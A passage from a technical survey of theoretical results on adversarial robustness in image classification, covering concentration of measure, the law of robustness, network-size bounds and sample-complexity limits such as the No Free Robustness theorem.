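Yang and colleagues reply that these classes are not separated. That is true partly because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, any two inputs from different classes would differ by 2 in that feature, and a classifier that used only that feature would have 100% clean and robust accuracy at any radius below 1.

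However, overlapping supports are not enough to cause a trade-off. If η is 0.1 and the radius stays at 0.06, the supports still coincide, but the attack only reduces the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to 0.04. The reduced mean is still four standard deviations of the average above zero, so the averaging rule has a robust accuracy of 99.997%. A serious trade-off requires a radius that covers much of the distance between the class means, which is 2η in each weak feature.

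The proof needs ε ≥ 2η, where 2η is the distance between the class means in each weak feature. Yang and colleagues also argue that typical radii are much too small for the proof, because the gaps they measured between images are well above ε. Those gaps are between individual images, which can be much farther apart than the class means. In the example with d = 10,000, the class means are 0.06 apart in each weak feature, while the closest pair with opposite labels in a sample of 50,000 would typically be about 4.4 apart. The measured distances therefore don't rule out weak features in photographs that an adversary can reverse.

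### Classes on touching segments

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the label alternates along a line, and the distance between the classes is zero. When the perturbation radius is 0.1, the line has ten segments of length 0.1. An input at 0.53 is positive, and moving it down to 0.49 makes it negative. A perturbation within the radius can change the label of any input, because no point is more than 0.1 from either end of its segment.

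Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the line example, the Bayes-optimal classifier's robust error is all boundary error, while the robust error of the classifier that always outputs "positive" is all clean error.

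This identity holds for every distribution, and it doesn't imply a trade-off. For separated classes, the nearest-class rule makes both parts zero. Zhang and colleagues used the split to design a training method, TRADES, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\right].$$

Here f is a score whose sign is the predicted label, Y is the true label (−1 or +1), and φ is a loss that is larger when its argument is negative. The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes predictions that change inside the ball, and λ sets the balance between them. In the line example, TRADES approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier as λ grows and the constant classifier as λ shrinks to zero.

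The trade-off in this example comes from how often the label changes, and touching classes alone would not produce it. If the ten segments stay 0.1 long but the radius drops to 0.01, the Bayes-optimal classifier fails under attack only within 0.01 of the nine points where the label switches, so its robust accuracy is 82%. The matching argument of Bhagoji and colleagues shows that no classifier does better. Each point up to 0.02 to the left of a switch can be paired with the point 0.02 to its right, which lies across the switch. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one point in each pair wrong, which adds up to at least 18% of the line. The classifier with the best clean accuracy therefore also has the best robust accuracy, even though the classes touch. With many segments, the same is true whenever the segments are at least four times as long as the radius.

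Separation is thus sufficient but not necessary for avoiding a trade-off. If some photographs of cats lie next to photographs of dogs, no classifier can achieve full robust accuracy, but whether robustness reduces clean accuracy depends on how common such photographs are and how they are arranged.

### Separated spheres with nearby errors

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a task with two clearly separated classes. Inputs are spread evenly over each of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One class is the sphere of radius 1 and the other is the sphere of radius 1.3, so the classes are 0.3 apart in the l2 norm. The nearest-class rule classifies an input by whether it is more than 1.15 from the centre, and it has full robust accuracy at any perturbation radius below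 0.15.

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, its errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes grow least when they expand. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small disc around a pole, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

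This happens because the squares of all 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Across the sphere, any one coordinate follows a normal distribution with roughly that standard deviation. The top 1% of points are those whose coordinate is more than 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so the cap begins at a height of 0.104. Most other points are near height zero, and so about 0.104 from an error. In general, for a share μ of errors in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

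$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{2.326}{22.36}=0.104,$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula above, from the main text, is correct. The proof sketch in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of √2, which would make the result 0.147, and has μ where 1 − μ belongs. A point on the equator is 0.104 radians from the cap, and at such small angles the straight-line distance is almost the same. Gilmer and colleagues measured the distance from a million random points to actual caps, and the results matched the formula without the √2.

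The table applies the same approximation to other error rates. The last column gives the smallest possible share of the inner sphere within 0.15 of an error.

| Errors on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error | Share of points within 0.15 of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | at least 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | at least 60% |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | at least 8% |
| none | no errors | 0% |

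A classifier that is 99% accurate on the inner sphere therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 15% there, at essentially the same radius where a perfect classifier has 100%. The most accurate classifier is also the most robust one, so this isn't a trade-off. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this dataset the only way to become much more robust is to make fewer errors. The result still weakens the objection, because the existence theorem describes a classifier with no errors, and on these spheres a classifier can have nearly perfect clean accuracy and still have low robust accuracy.

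Trained networks behaved as the formula predicts. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million test points, but a targeted search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in ten million, the largest possible average distance to an error is about 0.23, somewhat more than the network's 0.18.

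However, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that did learn a perfect classifier when given unlimited data. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, whose shape is fixed by 500 numbers. With a million training points, most of those numbers were wrong, although random testing again found no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that works on this task. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner sphere and leaves the outer points isolated. Small perturbations hardly affect this result.

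### The same geometry for generated images

These results rely on concentration of measure, the property that any region with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost everything else. Normal distributions have it too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the inequality for them, in which regions with a flat boundary take the place of caps. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, then a region with probability Φ(α) grows to at least Φ(α + ε) when it expands by an l2 distance of ε. For an error region of 1%, α is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. This bound is the same in any dimension, but the typical length of an input grows with the dimension. In 3,072 dimensions that length is about 55, so 2.33 is only 4% of it.

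*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies this geometry to images from a smooth generative model, a function that turns a random vector into an image. Suppose the vector follows a normal distribution, and moving it a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. If two classes are equally likely, at least 68% of the images in each class then lie within L of an image of the other class. If L is small, even a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed images is therefore vulnerable.

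Assuming that a single continuous function generates every class rules out a gap between classes, because an input vector that produces a cat can be changed gradually into one that produces a truck. The image also changes gradually, and its label has to switch somewhere along the way. The two sides disagree about whether photographs form such a continuum, so a proof that assumes they do cannot settle the matter. Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* is closer to the result for spheres. It assumes concentration of measure within each class separately and concludes that any classifier with some error on a class is easy to attack on that class.

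### Limits for classes that fill the space of images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work directly with the cube of all possible pixel values. They take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within an l2 distance of ε from a misclassified image, with a probability of at least

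$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

U is the class's highest density, relative to images spread evenly over the cube. If the class consists of static, with every pixel value equally likely, U is 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.97%. A perturbation of size 1 is tiny compared with the cube's longest diagonal, which is 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

Photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube, which makes the bound much weaker. Suppose the images in a class used only half the range of each of their 3,072 pixel values and were otherwise random. U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would give no information until ε reached 18.4, a third of the diagonal. Real classes are even more restricted, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that highly concentrated classes "can be relatively safe from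 adversarial examples".

The formula is the same for l-infinity perturbations, but at a radius of 0.031 its lower bound on the probability is −4.1, which is uninformative even for static. A better proof would not help much, because if the label depended only on whether one particular pixel value was above 0.5, an adversary with that radius could change the label of just 6.2% of static images. Shafahi and colleagues mention that such examples show that their theorem is nearly as strong as possible in this norm.

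They also prove that an adversary can push at least one image of a class across the boundary if the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class and the class's support fills at least ½e^(−πε²) of the cube. At the l2 radius of 0.14 that Prach and Lampert mostly use, this share is 47%. Nearly all of the cube looks like static, so no class of photographs fills anywhere near that share, and the theorem does not conflict with separation at such radii. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that, on the sphere, a fairly robust classifier exists when each class occupies only a small region.

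Shafahi and colleagues argue that having more pixels does not by itself make robustness harder to achieve. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension but also doubles every l2 distance, so the adversary needs exactly twice the radius and the limits are otherwise unchanged. When they compared MNIST enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which lowers U. However, the comparison is weak evidence for a limit on all classifiers because it involves only trained networks.

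### Measuring the concentration of image data

Gilmer and colleagues already doubted that MNIST was as concentrated as their spheres. They found a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, that contained 1% of the digits but was at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were on average only 1.3 from the digits. A classifier could therefore make about as many errors as this network and still be much more robust.

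Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of check into a general method. For a clean error of at least α, the quantity of interest is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min_{E}\ \big\{\Pr(E_\varepsilon)\ :\ \Pr(E)\ge\alpha\big\},$$

where E is a possible error region and E with the subscript ε is the set of all inputs within ε of it. No classifier with a clean error of α can have a robust error below h. Their definition of robust error is the "exact in the ball" one, which agrees with the benchmark definition wherever small perturbations leave the true label unchanged.

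They could not search all regions, so they searched only those defined by simple shapes. For the l-infinity norm, they grouped images in the densest parts of the data into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and counted everything outside the boxes as the error region. For the l2 norm, they built the error region out of balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. The table compares the regions they found with the best adversarially robust networks available for comparison at the time. Each cell gives the error without perturbations, then with them.

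| Dataset and norm | Radius | Best region found | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.3 | 1.35% / 8.28% | 1.20% / 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2 | 1.5 | 1.08% / 2.12% | 1.00% / 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 14.22% / 29.21% | 12.70% / 52.96% |

By this estimate, concentration accounts for a robust error of at most about 29% on CIFAR-10, while the network's robust error was 53%. A smaller error region, covering 5.94% of the test images, expanded to cover 18.13%. There was almost no concentration in the l2 norm. At a radius of 0.98, a region covering 5.12% of the test images expanded to only 6.56%. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that the impossibility results should not discourage the search for more robust classifiers.

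The true limits could be lower, because a wider search might find regions that expand less. The CIFAR-10 search also overfitted. At 16/255, the region it chose expanded to 19.77% of the training images but 28.83% of the test images, so more data would probably have led to a better choice. Because the true limit could be lower on MNIST too, the close match there in the l-infinity norm is only weak evidence that the network was near its limit, as Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refines the estimates by searching over regions with flat boundaries.

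Mahloujifar and colleagues say, however, that finding a classifier whose errors fill a region that expands little might be much harder than finding the region, or infeasible. Their boxes put the errors on unusual images far from the dense clusters, while a real classifier also confuses ordinary cats with ordinary dogs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore admits only error regions whose images have sufficiently uncertain labels. Excluding regions can only raise the minimum, so the limit may be stricter than the table suggests for classifiers whose errors fall on images with uncertain labels.

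## Proofs about the size of network needed

The nearest-class rule proves that separated classes have a robust and accurate classifier, but it sets no limit on the size of a network that computes one. Other proofs show that a network needs a number of parameters (adjustable weights) roughly proportional to the amount of training data to fit a training set robustly, but may need exponentially many to robustly classify new inputs from separated classes.

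### Fitting a finite sample robustly

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. They take N training points with d coordinates each, in two classes, and assume a robustness ratio below 1/2. Under these assumptions, they prove that a ReLU network with N × d parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors, can correctly label every training point and the whole ball around it.

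For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. The theorem covers both the l2 and l-infinity norms. It applies to the measured CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.29 but not to the SVHN ratio of 0.66. For ten classes, ten such networks are enough, each separating one class from the rest. The estimate is plausible in practice, since Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of the training images under attack, and researchers have trained networks with small Lipschitz constants that fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

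Fitting the labels without robustness takes far fewer parameters, about √N (224 for CIFAR-10) plus the weights that connect the network to its input. With so few parameters, each weight has to store a few hundred labels in its digits. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) calculate how the number of parameters grows from there as the robustness ratio ρ increases. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the input weights.

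| Robustness ratio ρ | Range for CIFAR-10's N and d | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | up to 7 × 10⁻⁸ | √N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | up to 0.0036 | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), with a small error |
| from there to 1 | up to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ |

In this sense, robustness therefore requires no larger network only up to a ratio of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, some four million times below the measured 0.29. In the middle range, the network may mislabel a share of each ball. Kim and colleagues can make that share as small as they like, but the guarantee is weaker than robustness because an adversary looks for the mislabeled points. At 0.29 the formula gives about 3.5 billion parameters. That exceeds the figure from Li and colleagues partly because Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, while Li and colleagues count only nonzero connections.

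The savings at small ratios come from projecting the data from d dimensions to a smaller number m. The projection leaves the radius of each ball unchanged but may shrink the distance between two points to 0.4√(m/d) times its original length, so the balls stay apart as long as the ratio ρ is at most 0.4√(m/d). For a tiny ratio, m can be as small as about log N, and the network can then divide the projected space into numbered cells and memorize a label for each. At a ratio of 0.29, m has to be about 1,640 of the 3,072 dimensions, so projecting saves little.

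These main bounds are for the l2 norm, whereas 0.29 is an l-infinity ratio. But the usual l2 radii also give ratios outside the ranges where a small network is enough. Two images with d pixel values are at most √d apart in l2, so any radius above 0.1, including Prach and Lampert's 0.14, gives a ratio above 1/(5√d), however far apart the images are.

None of this proves that robustness at 0.29 is expensive, because the table lists only what is sufficient. Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some datasets, the first layer of the network needs at least

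$$\rho^2\,\min(N-1,\,d)$$

units. They prove it with a dataset that has one class at the origin and the other at the points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, one for each coordinate. The two classes are 1 apart, so the radius is ρ/2.

The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W with one row per unit. If W gives the same result for two inputs, the network's output is the same for both. W must therefore give different results for any point in the ball around the origin and any point in the ball around another data point. The differences between such points fill a ball of radius ρ around each unit point, so the null space of W, the set of input changes that W maps to zero, must stay at least ρ away from every unit point.

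With m units and d coordinates, the null space has at least d − m dimensions. The squared distance from a unit point to it is therefore at most m/d on average, so at least one of the d unit points is that close. It follows that ρ² ≤ m/d, or m ≥ ρ²d. For example, with three coordinates and a single unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the null space is a plane 0.58 from each of the three unit points. No single unit has a null space farther than that from all three, so at a ratio of 0.6 the network must have a second unit.

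For CIFAR-10 the bound is about 263 units, using the unrounded ratio of 0.2925. If every unit has its own weight for each of the 3,072 inputs, the first layer has about 800,000 weights. Another term in the lower bound adds only about 230 parameters. Ordinary image networks easily have this many units. For example, a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position, has 16,384 units if it uses 16 filters on a 32-by-32 image. It has far fewer than 800,000 weights because the positions share them.

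The width bound also holds in the l-infinity norm, where it jumps to min(N − 1, d) once the ratio exceeds 1/2. Doubling the CIFAR-10 radius to 16/255 would therefore raise the bound from 263 units to 3,072.

All these bounds are for the hardest dataset with a given ratio. The dataset in the width proof, expressed as images, is one black image and 3,072 images that each have one pixel value at its maximum. If the first pixel value were always above 0.6 in one class and below 0.4 in the other, a single unit would be enough at any l-infinity radius below 0.1.

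Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study networks in which every layer is narrower than the input. A network of width 12 can memorize any number of points if it is deep enough and doesn't have to be robust. But once the ratio of the perturbation radius to the distance between points exceeds a constant times N^(−2/k), there is a dataset of N points that no network of width k can memorize robustly, however deep it is. At width 12, this limit halves each time the dataset grows 64-fold. To keep the ratio fixed, the width must grow with log N, and Egosi and colleagues prove that logarithmic growth is enough when the ratio is small.

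As Kim and colleagues point out, "small" here means at most about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10, so this doesn't conflict with the 263 units needed at 0.29. The lower bound also has large constants, so for 50,000 points and a ratio of 0.29, it rules out only widths of 1 and 2. Egosi and colleagues show that a network at least six units wider than its input can fit any dataset at any l2 ratio below 1, given enough depth.

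### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, also arrive at N × d parameters, but they start from a different requirement. They ask how large a model must be to fit noisy labels with a function that changes slowly. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a function f with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − τ, then with high probability

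$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

where Lip(f) is its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. With p = N parameters, enough to fit the labels in the classical view, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10. To bring it down to a constant, the model needs about N × d parameters.

The law applies when the parameters have bounded size, the labels contain noise, and the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, a form of the concentration found on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. Under isoperimetry, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. The inputs may also come from a mixture of such distributions, for example one per class.

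The proof is easiest to follow when each label is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before seeing the data. It is nearly constant, so it cannot be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that the function outputs that label is below roughly exp(−d/L²). About half of the N points have that label, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−Nd/L²). For a collection of M functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most M times as large. A model with p bounded parameters behaves like a collection with log M of about p, so it can fit the data only if p is at least about Nd/L².

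For images, the most doubtful assumption is that the labels are noisy. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without noise, the model family could contain a smooth function with perfect accuracy, and no lower bound on size would follow. They suggest treating the hard part of the task as noise, measured by the errors that reasonably good models make on new data. The law also doesn't apply to a model if its training stops once the error has fallen to the noise level.

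Later work has relaxed the other assumptions, sometimes by proving a weaker bound. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded region, but their lower bound is only √(N/p), so N parameters are enough to satisfy it. They also prove that any function that fits the noisy data, whatever its size, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order N^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, N^(1/d) is 1.004, so this bound imposes no real restriction. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks, but the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that the limit is necessary for three-layer networks. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers weaker forms of concentration, models with several outputs,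 and dependent samples.

Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem is about predicting numbers, but the law also has versions for classification. *Does Order Matter* (2026) credits Das and colleagues with extending it to a family of losses that includes those commonly used for classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that classifiers also need on the order of N × d parameters to combine low training error with confident predictions that change slowly as the input changes.

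Even so, the law doesn't give a minimum size for high robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke's own construction shows how far apart the two can be. They build a function that meets the bound by storing every training point:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)\,y_i,$$

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. It takes N(d + 1) numbers to specify and fits all the labels when the training points are at least 1 apart. Yet on a new input that is more than 1 from every training point, it outputs 0, which predicts neither label.

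The reverse implication also fails. A classifier can have high robust accuracy on new images without a small Lipschitz constant far from the data, and without a training error below the noise level, since no classifier can predict noise in new labels. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error "a fantastic open problem". To compare with experiments, they assume that a low robust test error comes with a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

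On that assumption, Bubeck and Sellke make a comparison they call "highly speculative". In experiments on MNIST by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so the law taken literally would require 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, meaning the number of directions in which digits really vary, and get between 1 and 10 million parameters.

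For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, against 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. This prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which they set a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate that the effective dimension of ImageNet is about 40. With its 14 million images, that would require only 560 million parameters, which those networks already had. (They warn that such estimates may be too low for their purpose, because images packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.)

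### Classifying new inputs robustly

The size of network needed to classify new inputs depends on how complicated a rule it has to represent. Nakkiran argued that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than ordinary ones, and that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy may therefore come from the limits of current classifiers rather than from the task.

In one of Nakkiran's examples, an input is a list of n numbers. Each number equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With n = 40,000, the sum of the numbers averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. An adversary with an l-infinity radius of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse its sign every time. A classifier that looks at one number withstands this adversary but is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran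 proves that every classifier that adds up some of the numbers faces this trade-off, because using more of them makes the sum both more accurate and easier to attack.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off by first rounding each number to +1 or −1, which undoes the perturbation. It is right 99.997% of the time with or without the adversary. One could not tell from distances how complex the classifier needs to be, because any two different inputs are 2 apart, four times the radius.

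Rounding adds little complexity, but Nakkiran's example with the hidden string requires an exponentially long computation. He notes that a less extreme version, in which the hidden function is hard only for networks of the size people currently use, would also explain the trade-off.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for classes that are both well separated and linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them. In three dimensions, their construction starts with 16 points on a four-by-four grid at height 0.50. Each point gets an arbitrary label, then moves up to 0.51 if positive or down to 0.49 if negative. Points with different labels are at least 0.25 apart in the l-infinity norm, and a horizontal plane at 0.50 classifies all 16 correctly. An efficient algorithm can learn such a boundary from a modest number of examples.

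An adversary with a radius of 0.01 can move every point back to height 0.50, so a robust classifier has to encode the label of each grid position. This example has 16 arbitrary labels. With d coordinates and K grid positions along each axis, there are K^(d−1), which is about 10^1849 for K = 4 and the 3,072 coordinates of CIFAR-10.

To turn this into a bound on size, Li and colleagues use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose networks with M parameters could robustly classify at least 90% of the points for every choice of labels. A single larger network with about M³ parameters can imitate all of them, so its VC dimension must be at least 5% of the number of grid positions. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of parameters, here M⁶. So if the classes are 2r apart, M must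 be at least of order

$$(2r)^{-(d-1)/6}.$$

Substituting CIFAR-10's smallest distance, 0.212, for 2r gives about 10^345. The bound doesn't depend on the radius, because the points can lie as close to the middle height as the adversary requires. So a small network can fit a finite sample if the robustness ratio is small enough, but no ratio above zero rules out needing an exponentially large network for new inputs. The result also holds for any other family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

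Li and colleagues prove that a network of exponential size is always enough to classify separated classes robustly and accurately. Their proof approximates a version of the nearest-class rule over the whole cube of possible images. For CIFAR-10's distance between classes and perturbation radius, their formula gives more than 10^3,000 parameters.

### Whether the worst case applies to images

The lower bound means that some pair of separated classes needs an enormous network. Other pairs with the same separation, such as two classes that differ clearly in one pixel value, need only a very small one. We therefore can't tell from the distance between cats and trucks alone whether a robust network for them has to be large or can be small.

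Another theorem by Li and colleagues shows why the worst case shouldn't be read as a prediction. If nothing is known about two classes except their separation, classifying even unperturbed inputs without error can require exponentially many parameters, about 10^1033 at CIFAR-10's distance. Yet Yang and colleagues' ordinary network classified 93.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns zero error, but it suggests that photographs are far from the worst case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have further structure that makes robust classification possible.

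They then add linear separability, which makes unperturbed inputs easy to classify but leaves the task under attack as hard as before. That result would apply to photographs only if the information an adversary cannot erase from an image were related to its label almost as arbitrarily as the entries in a lookup table. If the relation were entirely arbitrary, networks of practical size would do little better than guessing under attack. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 43.51% accuracy on test images under attack, where guessing would give 10%, so at least part of the robust rule is simple enough for such networks, though the theorem might still describe the rest.

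Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because of limits on what practical networks can express, not because of existing algorithms. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. Their results are evidence against the simplest version of this conjecture, because they show that networks of practical size can represent a function that is right on the images other robust networks get wrong. It is unknown whether such networks can represent a function that is right on nearly all photographs, because the 10,000 added images are only a finite sample.

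A more realistic assumption is that images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Li and colleagues prove that if the surface has k dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k, instead of d, can be fully robust. But in that theorem the adversary can only move an image to other points on the surface. The usual attacks change pixel values without this restriction, so the result doesn't cover them.

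They also prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case. For classes 2r apart in the l-infinity norm, the required number of parameters can be as high as

$$\left(2r\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2},$$

up to constants. At CIFAR-10's distance, this formula is below one parameter unless k exceeds 138. The estimates that Bubeck and Sellke cite are much lower than that, slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. The upper bound is no more informative at this scale. Even for k = 10, with all hidden constants set to 1, it allows a network of about 10^230 parameters.

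## Proofs about the data and computation needed to learn one

Even if a robust network of practical size exists for photographs, a learner has to find it with limited examples and time. Either limit can rule out robust learning even when the classes are far apart and ordinary learning is easy. The proofs use artificial distributions, most of which differ from photographs in ways that affect the result.

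### The No Free Robustness theorem

Prach and Lampert's "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns the amount of data. For any number of training examples n, Prach and Lampert build a family of two-class tasks whose inputs have

$$d=\lceil \log_2 n\rceil+7$$

coordinates. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the logarithm is 15.6, which rounds up to 16, so d is 23.

The first 22 coordinates of each input are +1 or −1 at random. Together they pick out one of the 2²² = 4,194,304 corners of a hypercube. A table φ gives every corner a label, +1 or −1, without any pattern. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ:

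$$x=\big(x_1,\dots,x_{22},\ \delta\,\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{22})\big),\qquad y=\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{22}).$$

For example, with three corner coordinates and δ = 0.01, the corner (1, −1, 1) with label −1 becomes the input (1, −1, 1, −0.01). Each possible table defines a separate task, so the family has 2 to the power 4,194,304 tasks. The learner gets 50,000 labelled examples from one of them.

The theorem makes three claims about this family:

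- **A perfectly robust classifier exists.** It rounds each of the first 22 coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in the table. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of any of these coordinates, so the classifier has 100% robust accuracy at every radius below 1.
- **An accurate classifier is trivial to learn.** The sign of the last coordinate is always the label. This rule is linear, works for every table and needs no training data.
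- **No learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack.** An adversary with a radius of δ sets the last coordinate to 0, which leaves only the corner. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners. The labels of the other corners are independent of everything in the training set, so any prediction for them is right half the time.

Even a learner that remembers every corner it has seen therefore has an average robust accuracy of at most

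$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^{d}}=\frac12+\frac{50{,}000}{8{,}388{,}608}=50.6\%.$$

The choice of d keeps this figure below 51% for every n. If the inputs instead had 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 images do, the bound would stay below 51% until the learner had about 10^923 examples.

Two inputs with different labels sit on different corners, so they are at least 2 apart, and δ can be arbitrarily small. With δ = 0.001, the adversary needs a radius of only 0.001, and the robustness ratio is 0.001, compared with 0.29 for CIFAR-10. Steps 1 to 3 of the objection hold, yet no learner can find the robust classifier from 50,000 examples. A small robustness ratio therefore does not guarantee that robust classification is learnable.

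The 51% is an average over all tables, and particular tables can be easy to learn. If the label were the product of the first two coordinates, a learner that tried simple rules first would find that rule from a few examples. As with Li and colleagues' grid, the theorem applies to photographs only to the extent that the label depends arbitrarily on the features an adversary cannot erase.

Photographs are clearly less extreme than the hypercube, where the label of one corner gives no information about the label of the next, because similar photographs usually show the same thing. The robust accuracy of the network trained by Yang and colleagues already suggested this. Prach and Lampert claim only that CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same problem, and they support this with experiments on faint but informative directions in the images.

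### Enough data for nearest neighbour

Prach and Lampert also prove that an exponential amount of data is always enough. Suppose all inputs lie in the cube of possible pixel values and some classifier is perfectly robust at an l-infinity radius of δ. The nearest-neighbour classifier then averages at least 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 if the number of training examples is at least

$$n\ \ge\ 37\,\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^{\,d}.$$

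The proof divides the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides at most δ long. Two images in the same box are at most δ apart, while images of different classes are at least 2δ apart, so a training image in the same box as the test image must have the same label. The nearest-neighbour classifier is then correct under any perturbation smaller than δ/2, by the earlier condition s < 2r − 2ε. The chance that a test image falls in a box without a training image is at most the number of boxes divided by 2.718n, where n is the number of training images. This bound is 1% when there are 37 times as many training images as boxes.

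If the true δ were 0.106, half of CIFAR-10's smallest distance, there would be ten boxes along each of the 3,072 axes. The theorem would then require 37 × 10^3,072 images.

Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube, so a more realistic estimate is much lower. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance from a test image to its nearest training image falls as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. The rate matches data with about 28 independent directions, so halving the distance takes 2²⁸, or 268 million, times as many images. They estimate that bringing the nearest neighbour to an l2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

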